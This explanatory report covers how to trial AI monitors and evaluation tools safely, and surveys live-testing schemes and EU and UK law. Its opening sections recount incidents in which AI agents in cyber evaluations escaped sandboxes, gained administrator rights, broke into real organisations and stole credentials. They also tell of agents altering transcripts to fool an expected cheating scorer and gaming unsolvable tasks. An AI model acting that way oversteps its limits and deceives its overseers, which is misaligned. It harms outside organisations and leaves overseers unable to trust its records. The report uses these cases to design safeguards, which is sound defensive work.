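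Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July a security tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity inside its own network. The activity was not part of the attack on Hugging Face, but while investigating it, staff found credentials that matched those stolen from Hugging Face. They made the connection on 20 July, a week after the break-in ended.

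OpenAI had missed earlier chances. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. On 4 July the agents' activity brought down the package server. Staff rebuilt it and restarted the cyber tests on 7 July, and a day later agents were on the internet again.

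OpenAI has since removed that server from the research environment and put high-risk code behind two separate layers of network control. It is also developing tools that can stop every evaluation of a given type. In August, OpenAI said that a significant number of training and test runs were still paused until it could move them to more secure systems.

### An open connection and a deliberate one

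Anthropic's models had permission to break into the computers of fictional companies. The exercises ran in an environment belonging to Irregular, a firm that tests AI models' hacking abilities. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but in fact they did. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular.

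Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic noticed the incidents for months. Anthropic began searching its records on 23 July, after OpenAI's disclosure, and stopped all cyber evaluations the same day. It found that models had broken into the real systems of three organisations in six of 141,006 test runs. In one run, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real computers. Anthropic could reach only two of the three organisations at first, and neither had detected the break-ins.

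The search also missed a fourth break-in, from January 2026, which Anthropic found in an overlooked set of transcripts while gathering material for a review by METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. In July, Anthropic had called the incidents closer to operational failures than to model failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It now thinks the models interpreted the evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly, and that it should not have relied so heavily on what they wrote about their beliefs.

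The internet connection in AISI's tests was deliberate. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* reports that the model involved, Claude Mythos 5, did not escape its *sandbox* (an isolated computing environment), and that AISI found no resulting real-world harm. The mistake was assuming that agents with an open connection would keep to their task.

### What applies to a monitor that only reads

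Rules about how to set an agent's task matter mainly for evaluation tools, because a monitor in shadow mode has no target to attack. They also matter if the monitor is itself an agent that can run programs or browse the web. The simplest precaution is not to give the monitor these abilities.

METR found that agents had made small changes to parts of about 7% of the transcripts it examined. The agents wrongly expected an automatic scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating, so they worked out how to make one command look like another. A monitor reading those transcripts would have judged actions that never took place.

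Anthropic also replayed the break-ins through several of its monitors, and its new live monitors reliably caught them. But a monitor that reviews models' reasoning afterwards would have missed the malicious package, because the model's insistence that it was in a simulation misled the monitor too. The bank's monitor could make the same mistake if the assistant wrote "the customer has passed the security check" before disclosing a balance. The monitor should therefore receive the result of the check from the system that ran it.

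### Limiting what the tool can reach

*Read-only access* keeps a faulty monitor from changing anything. Even a well-made monitor needs this limit, because fraudsters write some of the text it reads and, if it is built on a language model, they can include instructions for it. Those instructions may cause a wrong verdict, but a monitor that can only return "safe" or "unsafe" can't issue a refund. When the bank later moves to enforcing mode, its own software should carry out the verdicts so that the monitor has no direct control over accounts.

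*Least permission* means giving each component only the access it needs. Before the incident, many of OpenAI's research runs shared one credential for the package server. Agents first used it to leave messages and later to obtain administrator rights. If each component has its own credential, a bank can cut off one tool without disturbing the others and can tell from its records which tool did what. The monitor's credential should give access only to the conversation feed.

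*Verified network isolation* means testing that the sandbox is cut off from outside networks, rather than assuming it is. Anthropic concedes that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes what Anthropic now asks of outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. By default, the sandbox should have no outside connection except to the model itself, and testers should confirm this before every evaluation. They should also have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox and try to escape, under close supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox.

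The prompts should also change from "You do not have internet access" to "You should not access the internet". If the first sentence is wrong, it gives the model a reason to treat real companies as part of the exercise. The second is a valid instruction even if the model does have access.

The bank can test its monitor's isolation more simply by trying to send a harmless message from the monitor's server to an outside address. The attempt should fail and set off an alert. If the message is blocked but no alert appears, the alarm is faulty. Staff should repeat the test through every service the monitor shares with other systems, since OpenAI's agents got out through a shared service. A second barrier helps only if it doesn't depend on the same service as the first.

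### Giving someone the power to stop

At OpenAI, the people who knew of the problem were not the people with authority to act on it. One team had seen the messages in May, and responders had seen them again in June, but OpenAI says their significance was not apparent to the leaders who handled the outage in July. A trial needs a named owner who receives every warning and can stop the trial without asking anyone. It should restart only with the owner's approval, after someone has explained what caused the stop. OpenAI's tests resumed two days after it took the damaged server offline, before it understood what the agents had been doing.

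The owner also needs *stop rules*, because people tend to explain warnings away, as the on-call staff did in June. Anthropic describes a similar problem in its training, where human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training tasks as false positives. For its most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody responds.

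The harm a tool can do before it stops depends on its speed. If it takes *n* harmful actions a minute, the total is about

*n* × (minutes to notice + minutes to decide + minutes to shut down)

Half an hour is quick enough to decide whether to stop a trial when a monitor is slowing the assistant a little, but an evaluation tool that can affect several accounts a minute needs an automatic stop. Neither stop rule should depend on the tool being tested, because a rule that counts a monitor's alarms may never take effect if the monitor breaks.

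A *rehearsed rollback* shows whether a shutdown stops everything. By 23 July, OpenAI had reports that all work with the research model and related models had ended, but it later found one more version, which it shut down on 29 July. Rebuilding the package server also failed to restore a safe state. It removed the message board, but agents set up another within days. On 19 July, agents based on a different model regained administrator rights using material that earlier agents had left behind. A rehearsal should therefore end with a search for leftover accounts, keys and running copies.

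The bank should also keep its existing safeguard running beside the new tool. OpenAI did not run its monitors of agents' reasoning on the evaluations in the Hugging Face incident. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI had made the monitors better at detecting this kind of behaviour after studying the incident. OpenAI also found that models could be over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure on ExploitGym when they ran with the released ChatGPT's instructions and software.

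Unlike OpenAI, which wanted to measure what the models could do without safeguards, the bank has no reason to remove them in a monitor trial. It can send the same conversations to the old check and the new monitor and record their verdicts separately.

### Keeping the evidence clean

The bank should *keep trial verdicts separate from training data*. If the assistant's developer trains it on the monitor's verdicts, the assistant may learn to evade the monitor rather than stop the behaviour it flags. When Anthropic built a monitor for its training environments, it modified the design to avoid rewarding models for evading the monitor.

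The bank should keep the verdicts in a store that the training system cannot access, because an intention to keep them out of training is not enough. Anthropic tries hard not to train models on their written reasoning, because the models might learn to hide it. It still found that a fraction of its training runs had accidentally used that reasoning because of several misconfigurations.

*Independent logs* protect the evidence from the AI system and from the supplier. The altered transcripts at OpenAI show why the assistant should not be able to edit the record of its own actions. If only the supplier keeps the monitor's verdicts, the bank cannot check a claim that the monitor caught a fraud or find out what the monitor read before a leak. The bank's own systems should record each input, verdict and resulting action, along with the monitor's version and the safeguards in force. The Decoder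 reports that METR wants investigators of such incidents to establish similar facts, including which models were involved and which safeguards were active. The bank also needs a list of all its logs, or a search may miss some, as Anthropic's first search did.

### Telling the people outside

Outsiders can't protect themselves from a test they don't know about. Anthropic identified the first three break-ins on Friday 24 July and, the following Monday, notified the organisations it could reach. It acted quickly once it knew, but the earliest of the three had happened in April, and on 30 July Anthropic was still trying to reach the third organisation.

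*Prompt notice* can also help the tester. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about stolen credentials, Hugging Face had already replaced two of them and had found traces of OpenAI's server in its own investigation. By comparing notes, the companies worked out that they were probably investigating the same incident. Before a trial, an operator should have contact details ready for anyone the trial could affect, including suppliers and companies that share the operator's systems. It should also decide who may send the notice, so that getting approval doesn't delay it.

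### When the outside tester is the risk

The bank must also protect its customers and secrets from the people testing the monitor. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, examine a related problem for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank. They drew on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts in total. Google supported the project, which matters because the paper weighs the interests of AI developers against those of outside testers.

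Hurel and colleagues identify seven risks: theft of the model, reconstruction of its capabilities, manipulation of the model, bypassing of its safety measures, accidental exposure, compromised credentials, and persistent access. They study external evaluation of closed frontier models, so several of the risks concern a developer's trade secrets. The last three matter most for a bank that lets a supplier's monitor read customers' conversations. An engineer might copy a conversation into an error report, a thief might steal the supplier's access key, or the key might still work a year after the trial.

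The paper also distinguishes three levels of access. At the lowest, a tester sees only the model's outputs and basic documentation. The middle level can include some of the model's internal signals, and the highest gives full access to its internal workings. Each higher level allows more rigorous evaluation but carries more security risk. The bank's monitor can read conversations without access to the model's internals. A monitor that reads internal signals would probably need the cooperation of the company that made the model.

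The proposed controls rest on principles such as least privilege, data minimisation, time-bound access and "assume breach", which means planning as though an intruder will get in. Suppose the bank sends the supplier 100,000 conversations over a 30-day trial. A break-in on the last day would expose all of them if the supplier keeps everything, but only about 23,000 if it deletes each one after seven days. The bank can keep its own copies of any that reviewers still need. It can also replace names and account numbers before sending anything, but it should give each customer a distinct label and use it throughout. If two customers are both labelled "customer", the monitor can't detect that one is asking for the other's balance.

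OpenAI is adding decoys to its research systems to detect intruders, and the bank can use the same idea to detect leaks. It can put a few invented customers into the conversations it sends, each with a telephone number that appears nowhere else. If somebody rings one of those numbers, the conversations have probably leaked. They may have leaked even if nobody rings, since a thief may never use the invented records.

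Too much secrecy can also hide a bad result. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report, except the broad scope and terms of the work. But METR states at the start of the report that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the text notes it. The bank could similarly remove customers' details from anything the supplier's engineers publish, but let them state whether the removals affected their findings.

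### The bank's safeguard plan

The table applies each safeguard to both of the supplier's tools, the monitor in shadow mode and the fake customer.

| Safeguard | Monitor in shadow mode | Fake customer on the live assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | Receives copies of conversations and returns only verdicts | Impossible, so the bank confines its actions to test accounts |
| Least permission | A key to the conversation feed that expires with the trial | A login for 20 test accounts with low payment limits |
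| Network isolation | No outside connection; staff test this daily | A connection to the assistant only |
| Named owner | The head of compliance, with a deputy at night | The same person, on duty whenever the tool runs |
| Stop rule | An attempted outside connection, a call to a decoy number, or slower replies from the assistant | Any request that reaches a real customer's account |
| Rollback | Cut the feed, cancel the key, delete the supplier's copies | Stop the tool, cancel the login, reset the test accounts |
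| Existing safeguard | Compliance staff keep reading conversations | Fraud detection stays on |
| Training data | Verdicts go to a separate store | A label keeps test conversations out of training |
| Independent logs | The bank records inputs and verdicts | The bank's account system records every action |
| Notice | Customers whose conversations leak | Customers or other banks that the test affects |

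The monitor's side of the plan takes little work, most of it before the trial. The main technical choice is how to deliver conversations to the monitor. The assistant should put a copy of each one in a queue and reply to the customer without waiting for a verdict. If the monitor slows down and the queue fills up, the bank should discard the extra copies rather than delay customers. It must count the discarded copies, or it will mistake conversations the monitor never received for ones the monitor passed.

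The stop rule for slower replies needs a specific threshold. If the assistant normally answers within two seconds, the bank might cut the feed whenever the typical reply time stays above three seconds for five minutes. A false stop loses a few hours of data, so the bank can use a sensitive rule. The bank should rehearse the cut on a weekday morning with the supplier's engineers present, and check afterwards that the old key no longer works.

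The fake customer needs more care because it can succeed, and instructing the tool to affect only test accounts doesn't guarantee that it will. The bank's account system should therefore refuse any request from the tool's sessions that involves an account outside the list of 20 test accounts. The test accounts should also use the bank's own phone numbers and addresses, so that a warning text about a cancelled card doesn't go to a stranger.

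Speed is another reason to enforce the limit automatically. Suppose the fake customer makes three attempts a minute. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting serious misbehaviour, and then allows up to 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. In that hour, the fake customer could make 180 more attempts before anyone stopped it. An automatic block can end the session at the first request for a real account.

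The bank also has to decide when the tool should stop attempting a task. OpenAI reports that its models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks before the incident, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board came from this group. Agents that could not solve their task looked for another way to pass. In May, OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) had listed unsolvable tasks as a threat to the accuracy of scores, and in July they proved to be a threat to outsiders too.

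If the assistant works properly, the fake customer will have no way to obtain the stranger's balance. If the supplier scores the tool only on disclosures, a capable tool may then look for other routes into the account system. The bank can avoid this by allowing, say, 40 attempts and counting "no disclosure after 40 attempts" as a complete result. To confirm that the tool can succeed against a flawed assistant, the bank can first run it on a deliberately weakened copy, away from the live system.

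Fraud detection may freeze the test accounts. The bank should record this as a result and leave the detection on, since a real fraudster would face it too. To learn how the assistant would behave without that protection, the bank should use the copy. It should also use the copy if it can't create test accounts that the live assistant treats exactly like real ones, because otherwise it would have to aim the tool at customers.

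## What do existing live-testing schemes require, and what have they found?

Public schemes for testing AI in real use have mostly tested AI applications, not the tools that monitor them. Singapore and the United Kingdom run programmes in which outside specialists help organisations test their applications. A hospital trust in Leeds and insurance regulators in 12 American states have trialled checking tools, which is closer to what the bank is planning. Their published accounts don't show how often the tools were right. The European Union's detailed conditions for testing AI on the public mostly apply to products not yet on the market.

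### Singapore: live applications, but not live traffic

The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), began its Global AI Assurance Pilot in February 2025. According to the foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), the pilot paired 17 organisations that had built or deployed generative AI applications with 16 firms that specialise in testing them. About half of the 33 participants were based in Singapore. Sixteen of the 17 applications were live, although seven of those were in beta or open only to a limited group. Twelve applications served an organisation's own staff and five served the public.

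The tester had to be a different organisation from the one that built or deployed the application. IMDA and the foundation did not ask to see the test results. This may have made it easier to recruit companies, but it means the main report describes how participants tested the applications and not how well the applications performed.

One of the applications, at Changi General Hospital, summarises medical reports and recommends follow-up checks for each patient. The tester, SoftServe, used the hospital's historical records, and experts had to add new annotations before a program could score the results. SoftServe first compared the application's final output with a human expert's answer, using a language model to score the summary. It then added two tests that needed only ordinary scripts. One compared the facts the application extracted with the expert's list of facts. The other ran the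 extracted facts through the decision tree in the medical guidelines to see which recommendation should follow.

The extra tests help locate errors. If the application recommends the wrong follow-up, it may have misread the patient's report, or read it correctly but misapplied the guidelines. Likewise, when the bank's monitor passes an unsafe conversation, staff should find out whether it missed the failed security check or detected it but classified it as harmless.

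Changi Airport had two firms test its public chatbot, AskMax. Guardrails AI worked with the airport's staff to invent types of traveller, then used people and language models to write many prompts for unusual situations. It looked for made-up answers, toxic content and needless refusals. PRISM Eval used an automated tool to try thousands of times to provoke unsafe content in six areas.

The testers measured needless refusals as the share of refused requests that the chatbot should have answered. This figure, like the share of false alarms among a monitor's alarms, is easy to misread because it could be 50% even if the chatbot refused only one legitimate question in 2,000.

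It is harder to establish which tests touched the production systems. Most testers ran their own software, which was difficult to install inside the deployer's network in the time available. They could instead send requests through the application's API, the interface that lets other programs use it, or work on data the deployer had exported. In at least two cases the tester worked in a staging environment, a separate copy for testing. The main report does not break this down by case, so some of the API tests may have reached the production version. However, testers could not use live production data. The pilot therefore shows that outsiders can test applications people already use, but it offers no evidence about tools that read those people's conversations.

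Most of the tests were also small. Many took 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks, and most testers used a few hundred test cases, although PRISM Eval and another firm, Verify AI, used tens or hundreds of thousands. A few hundred cases can reveal common faults but will usually miss rare ones. In a guest article in the report, Safeer Mohiuddin of Guardrails AI estimates that about 10,000 prompts are needed for 99.99% confidence of catching a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time. That estimate is too low, because 10,000 prompts, if independent, have only about a 63% chance of triggering the failure at least once. Reaching 99.99% takes about 92,000 prompts, and a test with 300 prompts has about a 3% chance of finding the failure.

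### What the testers needed people for

Thirteen of the 17 pairings had trouble finding or generating suitable test data. The foundation's strongest finding is that they needed human experts at every stage: to decide which risks mattered, choose the measures, label the test data, check automated scores and interpret the results. Human reviewers and language models acting as judges each took part in 13 or 14 of the 17 tests. (The report's table and text disagree about which of the two had 14.)

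A language model that judges an application's answers is an evaluation tool, and it can be wrong. Most testers who used one had experts mark some of the same answers and compared the verdicts. This was the closest the pilot came to testing the tools themselves. AI Verify Foundation also warns that an automated judge needs continuing checks for silent failures, and that organisations underestimate how much of their experts' time this work takes. That warning matters for the bank. If its compliance staff spend two minutes on each of 10,000 recorded conversations, they need about 333 hours, several times what many of the pilot's participants spent on the whole exercise.

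Participants also asked for common standards and for accreditation of testing firms. AI Verify Foundation's *What’s next?* reports that they want standards partly so that two testers who examine the same system reach the same result. The pilot could not show how far the industry is from that goal, because most applications had only one tester and the two firms at Changi Airport used different methods.

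IMDA and the foundation turned the pilot into a continuing scheme in July 2025. The *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026), an entry in the OECD's directory of AI policies, describes engagements of up to three months that end in a published case study or report. Testing firms can join to validate their own methods, so a supplier with an unproven evaluation tool has a reason to apply. The AI application being tested must use a language or multimodal model, be live or intended for live use, and teach the organisers something new. The sandbox provides neither a test environment nor regulatory approval. The company that runs the application remains responsible for protecting its users during the test.

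### The UK: real markets, with results still to come

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms, has gone further towards live use. Its AI Live Testing service is for firms ready to use AI in live markets, while firms still experimenting can use a different scheme, the Supercharged Sandbox. The FCA received 67 responses to the proposal it published in April 2025 and opened applications for the first group that July.

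The first group included Gain Credit, Homeprotect, Monzo, NatWest, Santander, Scottish Widows and Snorkl. The FCA (2026) announced the second in April 2026: Aereve, Barclays, Coadjute, Experian, GoCardless, Palindrome, UBS and Lloyds Banking Group, again through Scottish Widows. These firms began testing that month and were to finish by the end of the year. Some of their applications deal with customers directly, for example by explaining credit scores or supporting investment decisions. Others make payments, check identities or look for money laundering.

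Advai, a London company that tests AI systems automatically, is the FCA's technical partner. It also tested an application that checks messages for scams in the Singapore pilot. In the British scheme, Advai and the regulator help each firm work out how to manage risks and monitor its application once it is live. The scheme tests the firms' applications, and the FCA has not announced any way of checking Advai's tests.

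Real customers can encounter the AI during these tests, unlike in most of the Singapore testing. The FCA's announcement of the second group doesn't include how many customers are involved or what the firms tell them. The regulator has chosen to rely on its existing rules rather than write new ones for AI, so customers have the same protections as with any other product. The firms also have closer contact with their supervisor than usual.

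The FCA has not yet reported what the tests found, but it plans to publish an evaluation in the first quarter of 2027. In April 2026 it also promised a report on good and poor practice in the use of AI "later in 2026". FOW (2026), a financial news service, said in June that this report was still due later that year.

The bank could perhaps enter its monitor in a future round as a separate AI application. The FCA has already accepted anti-money-laundering software as a use, and that software also flags suspicious behaviour. The bank would need to make clear that it wants to learn how often the monitor is right, since a test of the assistant could easily leave that out.

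### Leeds: a monitor for radiology AI

Leeds Teaching Hospitals NHS Trust has trialled the Federated AI Monitoring Service (FAMOS) on AI tools that outside companies supply to its radiologists. FAMOS collects measurements from these tools and displays them on a dashboard, so staff can see whether a tool's performance is drifting or the images it receives have changed. The trust's *Insights from the FAMOS deployment at Leeds* reports that measurements appeared on the dashboard within 20 seconds of a tool's output. Annalise.ai and Qure.ai, two of the companies whose products FAMOS monitored, supported the evaluation.

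The arrangement carried little risk for patients because FAMOS does not diagnose anyone and lets hospitals compare results without moving patients' data off site. Radiologists also compared their own readings of cases with the AI's at regular intervals, which provided the kind of ground truth needed to test a monitor.

According to the account, the monitor revealed patterns of flaws in the images, so the clinical team could deal with their causes. It also reportedly showed that clinicians at one site were more prone to automation bias, or accepting an AI's output without enough scrutiny. If that is right, the monitor found a problem with how people used the AI, which a benchmark of the AI alone would have missed.

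But the author, Haris Shuaib, is chief executive of Newton's Tree, the company that makes FAMOS, and he gives no figures for its accuracy, since the 20 seconds measure only its speed. He also does not explain how the team established automation bias. Clinicians who nearly always agree with an AI may be careless, or the AI may nearly always be right. To find out which, the team would have to count how often clinicians accepted the AI's answer in cases where it was wrong. The radiologists' regular reviews could supply those cases, so the trust may already have the data it needs.

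### Twelve American states: a questionnaire on trial

The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which brings together US state insurance regulators, tested a simpler tool, a set of questions that examiners put to an insurer about its use of AI. Its four parts cover how many AI systems the insurer has and what they do, how it governs them, which of its models are high-risk, and what data they use.

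The NAIC's *AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot* (2026) set out the pilot's aims, mainly to learn whether the tool helps insurers explain how they govern AI and helps regulators understand the answers. The draft plan listed ten states, and California and Louisiana later joined, making 12. The pilot began on 2 March 2026, according to Fenwick's *NAIC Expands AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot Program to 12 States* (2026), and was to run until the end of September. NAIC minutes (2026) record that officials from the participating states met nearly every week. Some states used the tool's questions in examinations they had already planned, while others sent them to insurers separately. Each state's confidentiality rules protected the answers.

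The tool didn't interact with insurers' systems, so a bad question could waste people's time but couldn't interrupt a claim. The more serious risk was that an examiner might wrongly conclude from a well-written answer that an insurer had its AI under control.

The published results consist mostly of changes to the questions. The NAIC staff summary *AI Risk Evaluation Supplement* lists the changes between versions 4.0 and 5.0. In version 4.0, it was not always clear whether the questions were about AI systems or AI models. Since one system can contain several models, two insurers with the same software could have reported different totals. Examiners also needed an inventory of models, but the request for it was only implied in version 4.0. It is explicit in version 5.0. These corrections are useful, and the drafters could hardly have found all of them without trying the questions on real companies.

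The pilot was less suited to measuring whether the tool finds problems. The states could alter the questions, which makes their results harder to compare. More importantly, the plan did not include checking the answers against known facts. An insurer that has not noticed a fault in its own model will give an honest but wrong answer. The states could have tested for this by including a few insurers whose AI they had already examined in depth and counting how many of the known problems the questionnaire revealed.

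The tool also kept changing after the pilot. The Legal 500's *NAIC Releases Version 7.0 Of Its AI Risk Evaluation Supplement* (2026) reports that version 6.0 drew more than 20 comment letters, most notably from industry associations. Version 7.0 drops a question, which industry groups had opposed, about whether insurers test for "proxy relationships", in which apparently neutral data stand in for something else, such as race. It also lets regulators leave out simpler predictive models. On the other hand, it includes questions about whether the people who validate a model are independent of those who built it, and whether human reviewers have real authority to overturn the AI's decisions and ever do so. The NAIC planned to consider version 7.0 for adoption at its meeting of 14–17 November 2026, although the states had not tried out that version in the pilot.

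According to the NAIC's minutes, Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, which rates insurers' finances, said that when monitoring shows a model performing badly, one should check whether the insurer then changed a threshold, limited the model's use or added human review. He considers a dashboard that never leads to changes weak evidence. His point applies to monitors as much as to questionnaires, and by that standard the flawed images at Leeds are a better sign than the speed of the display.

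In a similar exercise, staff from 21 Australian government agencies tried out a draft AI impact assessment form between September and November 2024, according to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Findings and recommendations*. These trials are easier to arrange than the bank's because a form does not need access to anyone's conversations.

### What EU law requires of a test on the public

The EU's AI Act offers two legal routes for testing an AI system on real people before it is on the market. The test can take place in a regulatory sandbox run by a national authority (Articles 57 to 59) or outside one (Articles 60 and 61). This section describes the Act's conditions as adopted in 2024.

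In a sandbox, the company and the authority agree on a plan for developing and testing an innovative AI system for a limited time. If the plan includes testing in real-world conditions, they must also agree on safeguards for the people affected. The authority can suspend the test if it finds a serious risk that the company cannot reduce. At the end, the authority writes a report on what the company did and learned. Article 59 allows developers to reuse personal data collected for another purpose, but only for certain public-interest projects in areas such as health or transport. They must keep the data in a separate, protected environment, and the work must not lead to decisions about the people whose data they use.

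Outside a sandbox, Article 60 covers only *high-risk* systems, mainly those for sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as choosing job applicants or judging whether someone can repay a loan. The main conditions are:

- **Plan and approval.** The provider, meaning the company that develops the system or has it developed, submits a test plan to the national authority and registers the test. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the provider may treat the plan as approved, unless national law rules this out.
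- **Time limit.** The test may last up to six months. The provider can extend it by up to six more if it notifies the authority and explains why.
- **Consent.** People must agree before they take part, after receiving clear information about the purpose, the duration, possible inconvenience and their rights. They can leave at any time without giving a reason and ask the provider to delete their data. An exception exists for some police work.
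- **Reversibility.** Qualified people must oversee the test, and they must be able to reverse or disregard whatever the system predicts, recommends or decides.
- **Liability.** The provider remains liable for damage under the ordinary law. A sandbox can bring relief from fines under the Act, but it does not take away an injured person's claim.

The reversibility condition would exclude some of the most harmful mistakes an AI agent can make, such as sending money to a fraudster, so a test plan would have to require a human decision before each payment.

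The EU has since amended the Act through a package called the Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission had proposed extending tests outside sandboxes to high-risk AI in more kinds of regulated product, including medical devices, and letting the EU's AI Office run its own sandbox. It did not propose a separate route for testing monitoring tools on systems already in use. The proposal may have changed during negotiation, so a company planning a test needs to check each condition against the amended text.

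### Does the Act cover a new monitor on an old system?

Both routes apply before an AI system is placed on the market or put into service. The bank's assistant is past that point, so the bank cannot use them to test the assistant as it stands. The monitor is a different product, and if it is an AI system that nobody has yet marketed, its maker could ask to test it in a sandbox. The wording does not require the system being monitored to be new as well. But if the supplier already sells the monitor to other banks, the sandbox route no longer fits, even though nobody has measured how well the monitor works.

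The route outside a sandbox is narrower still, because the monitor itself would have to be high-risk. The bank's monitor probably isn't, because the Act lists AI that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk but makes an exception for AI that detects financial fraud. A monitor at a waterworks could be high-risk, because the list includes AI used as a safety component in the supply of water. A tool that watches employees' behaviour and helps to evaluate them could also be high-risk, under the employment heading.

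If the bank added a monitor to a high-risk system and it changed the system's decisions in ways not foreseen in the original assessment, the change might count as a *substantial modification*, which would require a new assessment. A monitor in shadow mode is unlikely to require one.

The Act therefore does not forbid the bank's trial, but it has no procedure for one. Under the Act, the bank would not need an approved plan or consent, and would face no six-month limit. Most of the rules governing the trial come from data-protection law instead.

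### When an outside tool reads the conversations

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies as soon as the monitor reads a conversation from which someone could identify the customer, even in shadow mode. The UK has kept broadly similar rules since leaving the EU but has relaxed those on automated decisions.

The supplier's legal position depends on what it does with the conversations. If it uses them only on the bank's instructions, it is a *processor*, and the two companies need a contract that covers security, confidentiality, subcontractors, and the return or deletion of the data at the end. If it also uses them to improve its product for other customers, it decides on a purpose of its own and becomes a *controller*, so it must justify that use itself. Suppliers of unproven tools have an interest in real data, so the bank should settle whether the supplier may use the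 conversations this way before it sends any.

Consent is only one legal ground for using personal data. The bank would more naturally rely on *legitimate interests*, for which the GDPR gives fraud prevention as an example. The bank must show that it has a genuine purpose, that it needs the data for that purpose, and that the customers' interests do not outweigh its own. A trial with 100,000 full conversations is hard to defend if 10,000 with the names replaced would be enough to answer the same question. Because the technology is new and reads conversations on a large scale, the bank should also expect to write a data-protection impact assessment, which describes the risks and how the bank will reduce them.

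Sensitive information makes this harder. A customer may explain a missed payment by mentioning an illness, and to use that health data the bank needs a further ground beyond legitimate interests, such as explicit consent or a national law that permits such use to prevent crime. Filtering out these conversations reduces the problem but leaves the monitor untested on them.

What customers must be told or asked changes from one step of the trial to the next:

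| Step | What the bank owes its customers |
|---|---|
| Replay or shadow mode, supplier acts only for the bank | A privacy notice that covers this purpose and this kind of recipient. If the existing notice does not, the bank must tell customers before it starts. Customers can object. |
| Supplier keeps conversations to improve its product | Separate information about that use and a separate legal ground for it, which may have to be consent |
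| Monitor alerts a member of staff, who decides | The notice, and a reviewer who actually considers the case |
| Monitor alone makes a decision with serious effects, such as freezing an account | A specific legal ground (a contract that requires it, a law or explicit consent), and usually a way to reach a person and contest the decision |
| Fake customer uses only test accounts | Nothing, as long as it never reaches a real customer's data |

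It is not always obvious whether an effect is serious, though some cases are almost certainly clear: a block that leaves someone unable to pay the rent is serious, and a ten-minute delay to a £20 refund is not.

### Whether to ask permission for a passive trial

The law will often let the bank run a shadow trial after telling its customers, without asking their permission, but that doesn't settle whether the bank should ask.

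The best argument against asking customers for consent is that the trial would then include too few unsafe conversations to measure the monitor's recall. Suppose that 60% of honest customers agree to the trial but only 10% of fraudsters do. Of 10,000 conversations, 20 of them unsafe, the trial would include 5,988 safe ones and two unsafe ones. The base rate would drop from 1 in 500 to about 1 in 3,000, and the bank would learn almost nothing about recall. The person who benefits from a good monitor is also often absent from the conversation. When a fraudster asks for a stranger's balance, the stranger needs protection, and it would be odd to let the fraudster decide whether the bank may test the monitor.

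Consent may also mean little in practice, because a customer who has just lost a card will probably agree to anything to continue, much as users of Claude Code stopped reading what they approved. Such consent might not be valid under the GDPR, which requires that people be free to refuse.

Defenders of consent can reply that a trial is passive only in its effect on the assistant. The conversations still go to another company, which may lose them or use them for its own purposes. Customers bear that risk while the supplier gains a tested product, and most of them will get nothing in return if the tool does not work. They also told the bank about their illness or divorce to sort out a payment, and the fact that the tool's verdicts had no consequences does not justify sharing those details with another company.

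Medical research offers a compromise. American rules for research on people allow an ethics board, rather than the researcher, to waive consent if, among other conditions, the risk is minimal, the study would be impractical without the waiver, and the waiver does not harm participants' rights or welfare. The bank could ask a similar panel, with members who represent customers and have no stake in the monitor, to approve the plan before the supplier sees anything.

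This seems better than asking every customer, provided that the bank removes what it can from the conversations and forbids the supplier to reuse them. The bank should still announce the trial plainly and let people object. Under the GDPR it can refuse an objection if it has compelling grounds, and preventing fraud may be one, but during a shadow trial it can usually leave the objectors out. It should count them and compare their account details with other customers', because a sudden run of objections from newly opened accounts would be worth investigating. Once the monitor can block refunds, the bank can't let people opt out, because fraudsters would do so to avoid being checked.

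## Why would an operator host an unproven tool?

A bank that tries out a supplier's monitor bears most of the cost, while much of the benefit goes to others. The supplier gains a tested product, and other banks can read the results without taking any risk. Lawmakers have done little about this imbalance. Illinois will require annual audits of the largest AI developers from 2028, and California is writing rules for AI auditors, but neither state rewards or requires trials of new monitoring tools. Companies therefore host trials mainly for their own reasons, which helps explain why most published trials come from developers testing tools they built.

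### What the host pays for

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the overhead of its expanded monitoring at roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored (the computing used to run models rather than train them). The share varies a lot between workloads. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, a spokesperson said that the figure reflects internal research and that customers will not pay for the monitoring. OpenAI did not disclose how much of its total computing it monitors, so outsiders can't calculate the total overhead. If it monitored a tenth of its inference compute, monitoring would add about 2% to the total.

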